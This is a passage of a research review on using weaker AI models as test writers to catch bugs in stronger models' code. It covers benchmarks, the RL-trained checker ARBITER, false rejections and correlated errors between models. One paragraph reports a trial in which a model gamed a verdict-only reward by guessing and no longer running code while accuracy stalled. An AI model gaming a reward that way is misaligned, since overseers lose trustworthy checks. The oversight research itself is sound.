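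With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B nearly matched the experts, probably because many wrong submissions fail on ordinary inputs. When it had to break one particular program, it succeeded less than half as often as they did. The experts did far better when they could read the program (93.3%) than with one general input (56.2%), but 16 of the 19 models did worse when they could read it. The two tasks used different samples of wrong submissions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models of that generation gained little from reading the code. The models did worst on programs that were too slow. Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers and 21% of those that exceeded the time limit.

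### Nine models in 2026

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with much stronger models. They used the wrong programs from UOJ-Bench, but its hacking sets contain no correct programs, so a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score. They therefore also built USACO-Judge, which has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five people and five models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B) wrote the programs. The easier part covers 18 problems from the two lower divisions, and the harder part covers 21 from the upper divisions. A third of the programs in each part are correct. In the harder part, the wrong programs are spread evenly by their score on the official tests, from failing nearly all of them to failing only a few.

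The test writer gets the problem statement and one program, but not the official tests or the reference solution. It returns a verdict and, if it thinks the program is wrong, a short script that prints a failing input. A judging system then checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it. The scores therefore measure how well a model chooses inputs, but a model that wrongly accepts a program never tries to break it.

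This table gives each model's hack success when it had one attempt per program and couldn't run code.

| Test writer | Parameters | USACO-Judge, easier | USACO-Judge, harder | UOJ-Bench, harder | All wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 32.0% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 33.9% | 36.8% | 20.1% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 55.0% | 41.5% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
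| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 77.3% | 58.9% | 30.8% | 42.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 70.6% | 57.2% | 31.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 84.9% | 71.0% | 38.9% | 51.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 91.2% | 79.0% | 57.3% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 94.5% | 87.6% | 67.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 90.7% | 92.0% | 77.0% | 81.5% |

The last column also includes the easier UOJ-Bench programs. These make up 1,525 of its about 2,125 wrong programs, so the column mostly reflects performance on them.

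Hack success rises fivefold from the weakest test writer here to the strongest. GPT-5.5's 92.0% on the harder USACO problems is close to the two human experts' result on TestCase-Eval, though the programs were different. The comparison also leaves out newer models that Hamdi and colleagues tested, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Parameter count correctly ranks the four smallest models but not the larger ones. GLM-5.2 beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 by 23 points. GLM-5.2 also wrote about 62,000 tokens per program on the harder UOJ-Bench set, against 38,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may explain part of its lead. But GPT-5.5 beat them all and wrote only about 11,000 tokens per program on that set.

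Deng and colleagues didn't measure how often each of the nine models could solve the problems, so their comparison doesn't show how closely a model's ability to break programs tracks its ability to solve problems. GPT-OSS-120B links their results to the earlier evidence. It broke 20.1% of the harder UOJ-Bench programs in their test and 20.2% in Xu and colleagues' test.

### Letting a small model run code

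The weakest model in that table rose from 16.1% to 40.6% overall once it could run code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about as much, from 31.3% to 57.8%, which put it above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score without tools.

The harder UOJ-Bench programs are all wrong. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B proposed an input for 88% of them, but only 16% of its legal inputs made the program fail. With tools, it could try an idea before submitting it. It proposed an input for 64% of the programs, and 59% of the legal ones made the program fail. But it also accepted or ran out of time on more programs, so the share on which it gave the right verdict fell from 88% to 67%. The tools still made the model better in the sense that matters, even though it would seem worse judged by verdicts alone, because a rejection without a failing input doesn't prove that the program is wrong.

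Deng and colleagues gave tools only to these two models and the one they trained. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would presumably gain from tools too, so the scores don't show how close a small model with tools comes to a large model with tools.

### Rewarding working counterexamples

Deng and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-35B by reinforcement learning and named the result ARBITER. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. The training set had 20,000 model-written programs for 6,145 contest problems, and 85% of the programs were wrong. About 40% of the programs were near misses that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100 on the tests.

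Accepting a correct program earned 1 point. On a wrong program, the model could collect the same amount in parts:

| Achievement on a wrong program | Points |
|---|---|
| The model rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Its script runs | 0.05 |
| The script prints a legal input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| The model names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The small rewards gave the model something to learn from before it could find real failures. The model earned an extra 0.10 for breaking a program that the official tests had accepted, so that it would not learn to defer to those tests.

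This split replaced a reward based only on correct verdicts, which had led the model to guess instead of running code. In a trial run with that earlier reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model went from running code an average of 4.9 times per program to less than once. Under the new split, a model that rejected every program without offering an input would average less than 0.1 points, and one that accepted every program would average 0.15.

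Training raised overall hack success from 40.6% to 62.7%. ARBITER tried to break more of the wrong programs than the untrained model with tools, and more of its attempts worked. The largest gain was on the harder USACO problems, where hack success rose from 45.9% to 79.4%. Penalising long answers throughout a comparison run shortened the typical answer from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and lowered hack success from 62.3% to 59.1%.

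ARBITER even broke a few programs that had passed every official test. One counted certain groups of three cows in a game like rock, paper, scissors. ARBITER compiled it and wrote a brute-force solution to compare with it. After fixing a mistake in the comparison, ARBITER packed 2,000 random cases into a single run because the comparison was too slow. The outputs always agreed, so ARBITER looked for slow code instead. The contestant had solved the hard part of the problem correctly, but a careless loop at the end runs c × c times for each group of c cows with the same strategy. ARBITER put all 200,000 cows in one group, which makes the loop run 40 billion times, and the program exceeded its time limit.

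Training also made up for a model's smaller size in an older study. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on tests that a correct program passed and wrong ones failed. They compared it with the same model without this training and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama on HumanEval+, a collection of 164 short Python tasks. All three models had to write both the inputs and the expected outputs.

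| Test writer | False rejections, one test | False rejections, 100 tests | Wrong programs accepted, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 30.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 38.6% | 22.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.5% | 26.0% | 17.2% |

The large model wrote better single tests, but the trained small model was ahead once the researchers combined 100 tests by voting. Ma and colleagues suggest that the small model's tests were more varied, which fits the result because voting helps less when tests tend to make the same mistakes. These models are now old and all of them reject far too many correct programs, but the reversal is a reason not to rank test writers by one test each.

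### Trying more often

An overseer can also run the same test writer several times. Deng and colleagues ran three versions of Qwen3.6-35B (without tools, with tools and after training) eight times on each program, and counted a program as broken if any attempt succeeded. Extra attempts helped all three versions, but one attempt by ARBITER still broke more programs in every set than eight attempts by the version without tools.

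Repetition has a smaller effect on verdicts. The researchers had ARBITER judge 64 candidate programs for each problem in OJBench, a collection of 232 hard contest problems, and picked one of the programs it accepted most often. When Qwen3-235B wrote the candidates, a random pick was correct for 37.1% of problems. One verdict per candidate raised this by 16.2 points to 53.3%, and seven more verdicts per candidate raised it by another 2.8 points to 56.1%. A perfect judge would have reached 62.1%.

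More inputs don't make up for bad ones either. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran candidate programs on the same inputs and favoured those whose outputs agreed with the most others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the official inputs worked much better than 64 random ones. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write inputs on which two given programs disagree. The reward was 1 for a legal input that separated the programs, 0 for a legal input that didn't and −1 for an illegal one, so training needed no expected outputs. The model's inputs did better than the official ones on the Olympiad problems and fell between the official and random ones on two other problem collections.

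### What happens to correct programs

Hack success doesn't penalize a test writer for rejecting correct programs. USACO-Judge can measure these wrong rejections because a third of its programs are correct. The last column below gives the share of accepted programs that were incorrect. Accepting every program would give 67%.

| Test writer | Runs code | Correct programs accepted, easier | Correct programs accepted, harder | "Accepted" verdicts that were wrong, harder |
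|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 51.1% | 24.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 81.7% | 61.4% | 40.8% |
| ARBITER | Yes | 85.0% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 90.7% | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.4% | 67.6% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 96.7% | 80.5% | 8.7% |

Running code helped most here. On the harder problems, Qwen3.6-35B without code execution accepted only a quarter of the correct programs, and more than half of the programs it accepted were wrong. Training then improved the reliability of an "accepted" verdict more than it increased the number of correct programs accepted.

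On the harder problems, ARBITER and Claude Opus 4.8 each rejected about a third of the correct programs, and even GPT-5.5 rejected a fifth. Without a reference solution, an overseer would need some other way to recognize these false rejections.

Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point for each false acceptance during training. At an early stage, this reduced the share of mistaken "accepted" verdicts on the harder problems from 22% to 19%. But the share of correct programs accepted fell from 77% to 63%, so the researchers dropped the penalty. An overseer of dangerous code might want to keep it, because one accepted bug could do more harm than many needless reviews.

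### The same checker on weaker and stronger coders

USACO-Judge would be well suited to comparing how well a small model catches strong and weak coders' errors, since both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B wrote programs for it. But Deng and colleagues break down its results by problem difficulty, not by who wrote the program. ARBITER missed about a fifth of the wrong programs on the harder problems, and these misses could come equally from all ten program authors or mostly from the best two.

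In two other experiments, however, they recorded ARBITER's verdicts separately for each coder. In the first pair of rows below, ARBITER judged candidate programs from two Qwen models on two contest collections. In the second pair, it reviewed successive versions of programs as the coder revised them. The lower row of each pair shows the stronger coder.

| Coder | Experiment | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
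|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Choosing among candidates | 88.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Choosing among candidates | 88.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Revising programs | 96.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Revising programs | 97.2% | 9.7% |

In both experiments, ARBITER let through more wrong programs from the stronger coder than from the weaker one, nearly twice as many in one and almost four times as many in the other, while it treated both coders' correct programs about the same. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is the closest to real oversight because ARBITER is derived from Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote worse programs than GPT-OSS-120B for the same problems at every difficulty level.

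The code ARBITER approved was slightly less reliable when it came from the stronger coder. GPT-OSS-120B wrote correct programs 68.6% of the time, against 46.2% for Qwen3.6-35B. But combined with the table, these shares imply that about 4.4% of the approved GPT-OSS-120B programs were wrong, compared with 3.1% for Qwen3.6-35B.

It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the kinds of errors stronger coders make. A strong coder mostly fails on hard problems, where bugs are harder to find whoever made them. The revision experiment also counts several versions of the same program, so a coder that keeps failing to fix an obvious bug produces many easy rejections, which makes ARBITER look better on that coder. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, where the candidates were separate attempts, and the gap is indeed smaller there. The results also cover only one checker and four coders,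 none of them close to the strongest models of 2026.

ARBITER still helped the stronger coder. In the revision experiment, GPT-OSS-120B started from programs that averaged 12.8 points out of 100 on the 12 hardest USACO problems. After up to eight rounds of revision, the version that ARBITER chose averaged 32.8 points, compared with 21.8 when the coder revised alone. The written explanation of the bug helped more than the failing input in ten of the twelve settings tested. Three competitive programmers read 400 of the explanations and judged 83% correct.

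The researchers then tried the pair on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which has six problems worth 100 points each. GPT-OSS-120B's expected score rose from 240 points to 385 with ARBITER's feedback, past the 361 needed for a gold medal. With feedback from the official judge, it reached 335. The official judge is never wrong about its own tests, but each query uses one of the 50 submissions allowed per problem, while ARBITER's reviews don't count toward that limit. The run with ARBITER could therefore start from 50 programs per problem and the run with the official judge from only ten, and the researchers did not match the computing power of the two runs.

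### A larger test writer that made almost no difference

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) reports a case where a bigger test writer didn't help. A 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote up to 500 programs for each task in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python functions. It also wrote about 12 tests per task, and a selection rule chose a program based on how the programs and tests agreed. The researchers then kept the programs but replaced the test writer with the 32-billion-parameter version.

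The share of tasks with a correct choice changed by 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ (378 tasks) and 1.2 points on HumanEval+ (164 tasks), or about two tasks on each.

Galanti and colleagues also checked whether a poor selection rule was hiding an improvement in the tests. They calculated how often a perfect selector would pick a correct program if it knew only which tests each program passed. With the small model's tests, it would succeed on 84.2% of MBPP+ tasks and 88.5% of HumanEval+ tasks. Another 6.5% and 5.4% of tasks had a correct program, but a wrong program had passed and failed exactly the same tests. Using the larger model's tests changed the perfect selector's success rates by only 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points, so the larger model mostly left out the same cases.

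This experiment differs from the ladder in three ways. The two test writers were close in ability on these tasks. With one attempt per problem, the smaller one solved 69.6% of MBPP+ and 82.6% of HumanEval+, and the larger one 77.9% and 85.1%. Both also wrote their tests from the task description without seeing the programs, so a strong model couldn't use its skill at tracing someone else's code to a rare failure, which helps on the ladder. The wrong programs came from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, whose mistakes on short functions are probably either easy to expose or involve a rule that both test writers overlooked.

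Better tests also could not have helped much on MBPP+, where even tests that separated every right program from every wrong one would have turned only about 25 of the 378 tasks from failures into successes.

Another result in the same paper suggests that model size matters more on harder tasks. Each model wrote both the programs and the tests, and the researchers compared choosing programs by the model's own tests with choosing them by some of the benchmark's tests. On MBPP+, using the model's own tests lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for the 32-billion one, so the larger model's tests were hardly better. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on many software libraries, accuracy fell by 15.0 points for the small model and 7.0 for the large one. The coder changed along with the test writer, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from its programs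 being easier to tell apart. The experiment with a fixed coder would have been useful on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, but Galanti and colleagues hadn't kept the programs.

### When a stronger test writer is worth having

How much a stronger test writer helps depends mostly on how hard the bug is to expose. On the easier USACO problems, Qwen3.6-35B with tools broke 79% of the wrong programs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tools 93% and ARBITER 97%. GPT-5.5 without tools broke 91%, so an overseer checking similar code could do without the strongest model. The UOJ-Bench programs are harder and more like the mistakes a strong coder still makes, since they had all passed a full set of tests before someone found the bug. On these, the same three small or mid-sized test writers broke 31%, 49% and 51%, while GPT-5.5 broke 77%. Tools and training greatly narrowed the gap, but ARBITER still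 trailed GPT-5.5 by 26 points.

The test writer's strength also matters more when it has to supply the expected output. The 2026 hacking figures all assume a judge that has the correct output. In earlier experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the smallest models gave less accurate expected outputs when they chose inputs that break programs, but better models did not.

Running ARBITER many times might close some of the remaining gap. At the prices Deng and colleagues list, a review by GPT-5.5 costs about 29 cents and one by ARBITER less than half a cent, so an overseer could buy about 65 ARBITER reviews for the price of one GPT-5.5 review. (These prices cover only the text the models write, not the cost of running the tests.) The researchers stopped at eight attempts, so nobody knows how well 65 would work on the harder programs. If ARBITER misses most of those bugs by chance, many attempts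 would find them, but if it never generates the right kind of input, only a different test writer will help.

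## Do weaker test writers miss the errors that stronger coders make?

A test writer can miss a bug that is too subtle for it, either because it never thinks of an input that would expose the bug or because it can't work out the right answer for that input. It can also miss a bug because it misunderstood the problem in the same way as the coder, so its expected output repeats the coder's mistake.

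Suppose an interval-merging function fails only on lists of more than 100,000 intervals. A test writer that interprets the specification correctly will still miss the bug if it never tries a list that long. Now suppose the coder overlooked the rule that intervals sharing an endpoint must be merged. Almost any test writer would try [1,4], [4,5], but one that overlooked the same rule will accept the unmerged output as correct.

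More attempts or a stronger test writer will usually help catch a subtle bug. They may not help if the coder and the test writer misunderstand the specification in the same way, because more tests from the same writer will all contain the same mistake. A clearer specification would help in that case, as would a test writer that reads the specification differently.

### Subtle bugs

In this invented example, a weaker and a stronger coder each write 1,000 programs. The weaker coder gets 50% of its programs wrong, with 80% of its bugs easy and the rest subtle. The stronger coder gets 10% wrong, with 20% of its bugs easy and the rest subtle. The test writer shares no misunderstandings with either coder. It catches 90% of easy bugs and 20% of subtle ones, whoever wrote the program, and it never rejects a correct program.

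| | Weaker coder | Stronger coder |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 500 | 100 |
| Easy bugs caught | 360 of 400 | 18 of 20 |
| Subtle bugs caught | 20 of 100 | 16 of 80 |
| Detection rate | 76% | 34% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 120 | 66 |
| Correct programs accepted | 500 | 900 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 19% | 7% |

The detection rate falls by more than half even though the test writer is the same. Accepted programs from the stronger coder are still safer, because it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

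An overseer needs both numbers. The 7% is the risk that a program is wrong even though it passed the tests, and the 34% shows how little the tests reduced that risk. Without tests, 10% of the stronger coder's programs would have been wrong. For the weaker coder, testing cut the risk from 50% to 19%.

The 7% also holds only as long as the stronger coder is right 90% of the time. If harder problems make half of its programs wrong, with the same mix of bugs, the tests will still catch 34% of the wrong ones. But out of 1,000 programs, 330 wrong ones will get through alongside 500 correct ones, so 40% of the accepted code will be wrong. An overseer who had measured only the 7% would not know to expect this.

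When a suite never rejects correct programs, the odds that an accepted program is wrong are the coder's odds of being wrong multiplied by the share of bugs the suite misses. In the example, the stronger coder's odds of being wrong are nine times lower than the weaker coder's (1:9 versus 1:1), while the miss rate is less than three times higher (66% versus 24%), so the stronger coder's accepted code is more often correct. When Deng and colleagues had ARBITER review two coders' revisions, the stronger coder's accepted revisions were more often wrong, because that coder's odds of being wrong were only about 2.5 times lower and ARBITER's miss rate rose by a larger factor.

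### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. Some engineers also wanted to run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and trust the output wherever the two agreed, so they would not have to work out the right answers themselves. A weaker model relies on the same kind of agreement when it compares a stronger model's program with its own. Both plans fail if the versions often give the same wrong answer.

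In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students did not discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th version.

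Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle they form at one of the points. They are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a gap in the programmers' grasp of geometry, not to the specification. Students from different universities made the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

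As an explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch the slips that only one programmer makes and leave the mistakes that many make. If so, when a stronger coder checks its own work more thoroughly, a larger proportion of its remaining errors would be ones that other coders also make.

Shared failures harm testing less than voting, though. Programs 3 and 20, from different universities, failed on 2,297 and 936 inputs. By chance they should have failed together on about two, but they did on 325. Suppose program 20 is under test and program 3 is the tester's own attempt. On the other 611 inputs where program 20 is wrong, program 3 is right, and any one of those would expose the bug. Comparing two programs fails completely only when they share every error that the tests trigger.

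Programs written by language models can also fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents (programs that let a model write, run and revise code), 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

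Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry error. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1) fit inside a circle of radius 2.2, because a circle of radius 2 around (2,0) contains all of them. The circle through the three points has a radius of 2.5, so the faulty programs report that the points don't fit.

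Eighty-seven pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Nearly all the outputs are yes-or-no values, which leaves only one way to be wrong, so comparing the two programs in such a pair would probably never reveal the bug. But the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex got past the 200 tests never failed, and comparing any of them with a faulty program would have exposed the bug. Voting also reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst groups still failed on 419, because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three members share.

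Two programmers can fail on the same inputs without sharing a misunderstanding, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and each programmer fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on 0.0025%. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. A count of shared failures therefore includes both subtle bugs and shared misunderstandings, and someone has to look at the wrong answers or the code to tell them apart.

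In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the code that 12 models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. They analysed ordinary and edge-case tests separately so that a few hard tests wouldn't dominate the result. Programs by different models differed more than programs by the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than chance predicts. Even programs that failed different sets of tests often contained the same underlying fault.

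They also measured how much voting among different programs helped. With five programs, voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style, so an overseer who wants a second opinion should probably change the model before the prompt.

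### Do accurate models make the same mistakes?

None of this shows whether a weak model's mistakes resemble a strong model's. The best evidence on that comes from outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models share more often than their separate error rates would predict. They took only the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Using only these questions keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

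On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for guessing among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

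Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. For the first leaderboard, it gives the following agreement rates for pairs of models from different companies. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy.

| Pair | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74% |
| Two average models | 60% |
| A strong and a weak model | 58% |
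| Two weak models | 52% |

A weaker model is more independent of a strong coder than another strong model would be, but it is also wrong more often. If we treat a test's expected output as the answer to one question, the test misses the coder's error only when the test writer gives the same wrong answer. Suppose that a strong test writer is wrong on 50% of the questions that the coder gets wrong, and a weak one on 90% (both figures are invented). The strong writer's wrong answers match the coder's 74% of the time and the weak writer's 58%, so the strong writer misses 0.50 × 0.74, or 37%, of the errors and the weak one 0.90 × 0.58, or 52%. At these agreement rates, the weak writer misses fewer errors only if it is wrong less than about 1.3 times as often as the strong one.

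This calculation overstates how well the weak test writer does, because it counts a test with a different wrong answer as a catch, even though that test would also reject a correct program. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they graded models' answers against another model's answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. When a weak model tests a stronger model's code, false rejections may be a bigger problem than missed bugs.

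It is unclear how well these percentages carry over to code. A program can be wrong in far more than three ways, which should make identical mistakes rarer, except where the output is a yes or no. Some pairs of models may also be more closely related than is publicly known. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. The limited evidence from code also suggests that models share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written solutions fail in similar ways, and in the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, 28.5% of the wrong submissions had checks that contained the same mistake as the code.

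Models can also share an error because none of them knows the relevant fact. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, took five short functions and planted a bug in each that broke a rule of some profession. Claude, Codex, Gemini and Amazon Q reviewed every function five times without being told the rules. None of them ever noticed that a medical coding function accepted the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding guidelines forbid. Another function swapped the fuel reserve times required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed this in all five reviews, and the other models never did. Claude presented the swapped times as the official rule in every review.

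Both bugs are easy to find once you know the rule. Tests that Zietsman wrote from the rules caught all five bugs, which is unsurprising because Zietsman already knew where the bugs were. The experiment is tiny, it used reviewers instead of test writers, and two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models. Still, it shows that a stronger test writer isn't necessarily better at catching this kind of error, because a weak model that has been given the rule can beat a strong model that hasn't.

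Combining several models doesn't always help either. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote code and revised it over several rounds while four reviewers commented on its security, efficiency, correctness and readability. With each round, the reviewers' scores moved closer together and became harder to change. The final code had fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws became more common. Mixing different models didn't fix this, since models from different families often missed the same problems.

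### Model errors and human errors

Zietsman cites *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, the 2025 paper with the formula for correlated tests, as confirmation that test writers share coders' errors. Ma and colleagues measured something different, and their result is easy to misinterpret.

TCGBench contains 1,840 recent problems from three programming contest sites, along with people's wrong submissions to each. Three models, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models, first wrote 50 complete tests per problem. Few of the tests agreed with a correct solution. The suites often caught less than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own programs passed these tests easily. On older AtCoder problems, whose official tests are public, the models' programs did much better on the model-written tests than on the official ones.

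The tests improved when a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. On the AtCoder problems, 100 random inputs caught 83% of the wrong programs and all of them on 22% of the problems. To do better than random inputs, Ma and colleagues built SAGA, in which a model reads ten correct solutions that people wrote for the same problem and works out which special cases they guard against. The model also compares people's failed submissions with their corrected versions, looking for inputs on which the two differ. It then writes scripts that generate test inputs and code that checks whether the inputs are legal. With only 50 tests, SAGA caught 94% of the wrong programs on the AtCoder problems and all of them on 41% of the problems.

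This table gives the results on 270 newer problems from all three sites, with 50 tests each.

| Source of the tests | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes complete tests (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Small changes to existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, correct human solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA, failed human attempts and their corrections only | 88.2% | 26.7% |
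| SAGA, both | 90.6% | 32.6% |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on SAGA's output | 89.4% | 29.1% |

The failed attempts seem to contain information that correct solutions don't. When Ma and colleagues removed them and gave SAGA twice as many correct solutions instead, verifier accuracy on the Codeforces problems fell from 47.1% to 38.7%. But the wrong programs in the evaluation are also failed human attempts at the same problems, so SAGA may have already seen the errors it had to catch. An overseer with a new problem would have no such attempts to study, so the small trained model is more relevant to that case. It learned from 15,000 other problems and did nearly as well as SAGA, although it too relied on a correct solution for its expected outputs.

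Ma and colleagues also compared models' errors with people's errors. They recorded how each wrong program failed, then used principal component analysis to reduce those records to two coordinates and plot them. The models' errors clustered together, while people's errors were widely spread. Tests built mainly from model-generated data missed many more of the human errors than of the model errors. Ma and colleagues call this a homogenisation trap, in which tests target the kinds of mistakes that models make.

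That may worry someone who uses the tests to grade people, but it isn't bad news for someone overseeing a model, because the tests did better on the kind of coder being overseen. A likely reason is that one well-chosen input can expose many similar errors. The comparison varied neither the test writer's strength nor the coder's, so it doesn't show whether a weak test writer misses a strong coder's errors, or whether a test writer misses the errors it would make itself. The finding that models' programs pass the models' own tests does concern shared errors, but there the coder and the test writer were equally strong.

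Another result shows that generated tests miss some model errors. The tests in LiveCodeBench combine model-generated inputs with outputs from correct solutions. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

These percentages are shares of *accepted* programs that were wrong, like the 19% and 7% in the invented example, so they don't show how many wrong programs the tests caught. The 40% could come from a suite that caught only a third of the wrong programs, if half of the solutions to hard problems were wrong, or from one that caught 83%, if 80% were wrong. The result is a good reason to doubt scores on LiveCodeBench, but it isn't evidence that its tests are especially likely to miss strong models' errors.

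An experiment in the same paper's appendix is more useful for choosing test writers. Ma and colleagues mixed inputs from two models and measured average verifier accuracy as the suite grew to 50 tests. On the Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.20, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model alone scored 0.17, and the mixture scored 0.26. Since the mixture beat the better model, the two models must have missed partly different cases. A weak test writer may therefore be worth adding to a strong one even if it would be a poor replacement.

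### A grid of coders and test writers

An experiment that answered this question directly would have several models, from weak to strong and from different developers, write programs for the same problems. The same models, and perhaps some people, would also write tests for those problems. Running each writer's tests on each coder's wrong programs would give a detection rate for each pair of test writer and coder. Running the tests on the coders' correct programs would give a false rejection rate for each pair.

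Each column shows which test writers are best at catching one coder's errors, and each row shows how one test writer fares as the coder improves. If a test writer and a coder share misunderstandings, their cell should be lower than expected from the rest of its row and column. Suppose models A and B are equally able, but B's bugs are a little subtler. Here are two invented sets of results.

| | Only subtlety matters | Shared misunderstandings matter too |
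|---|---|---|
| A's tests on A's programs | 70% | 55% |
| A's tests on B's programs | 60% | 60% |
| B's tests on A's programs | 70% | 70% |
| B's tests on B's programs | 60% | 45% |

In the left-hand column, both test writers do ten points worse on B's programs. In the right-hand column, each does 15 points worse than the other on the programs that it wrote itself. The same comparison works for a weak test writer and a strong coder. If every test writer's detection rate drops as sharply as the weak model's on the strong coder's programs, the bugs are subtle. If the weak model's rate drops much more than the others', the difficulty of the bugs isn't the only cause. The weak model could share a misunderstanding with the coder, or it may lack a particular skill needed to catch those bugs. Someone would have to read its wrong expected outputs to tell which.

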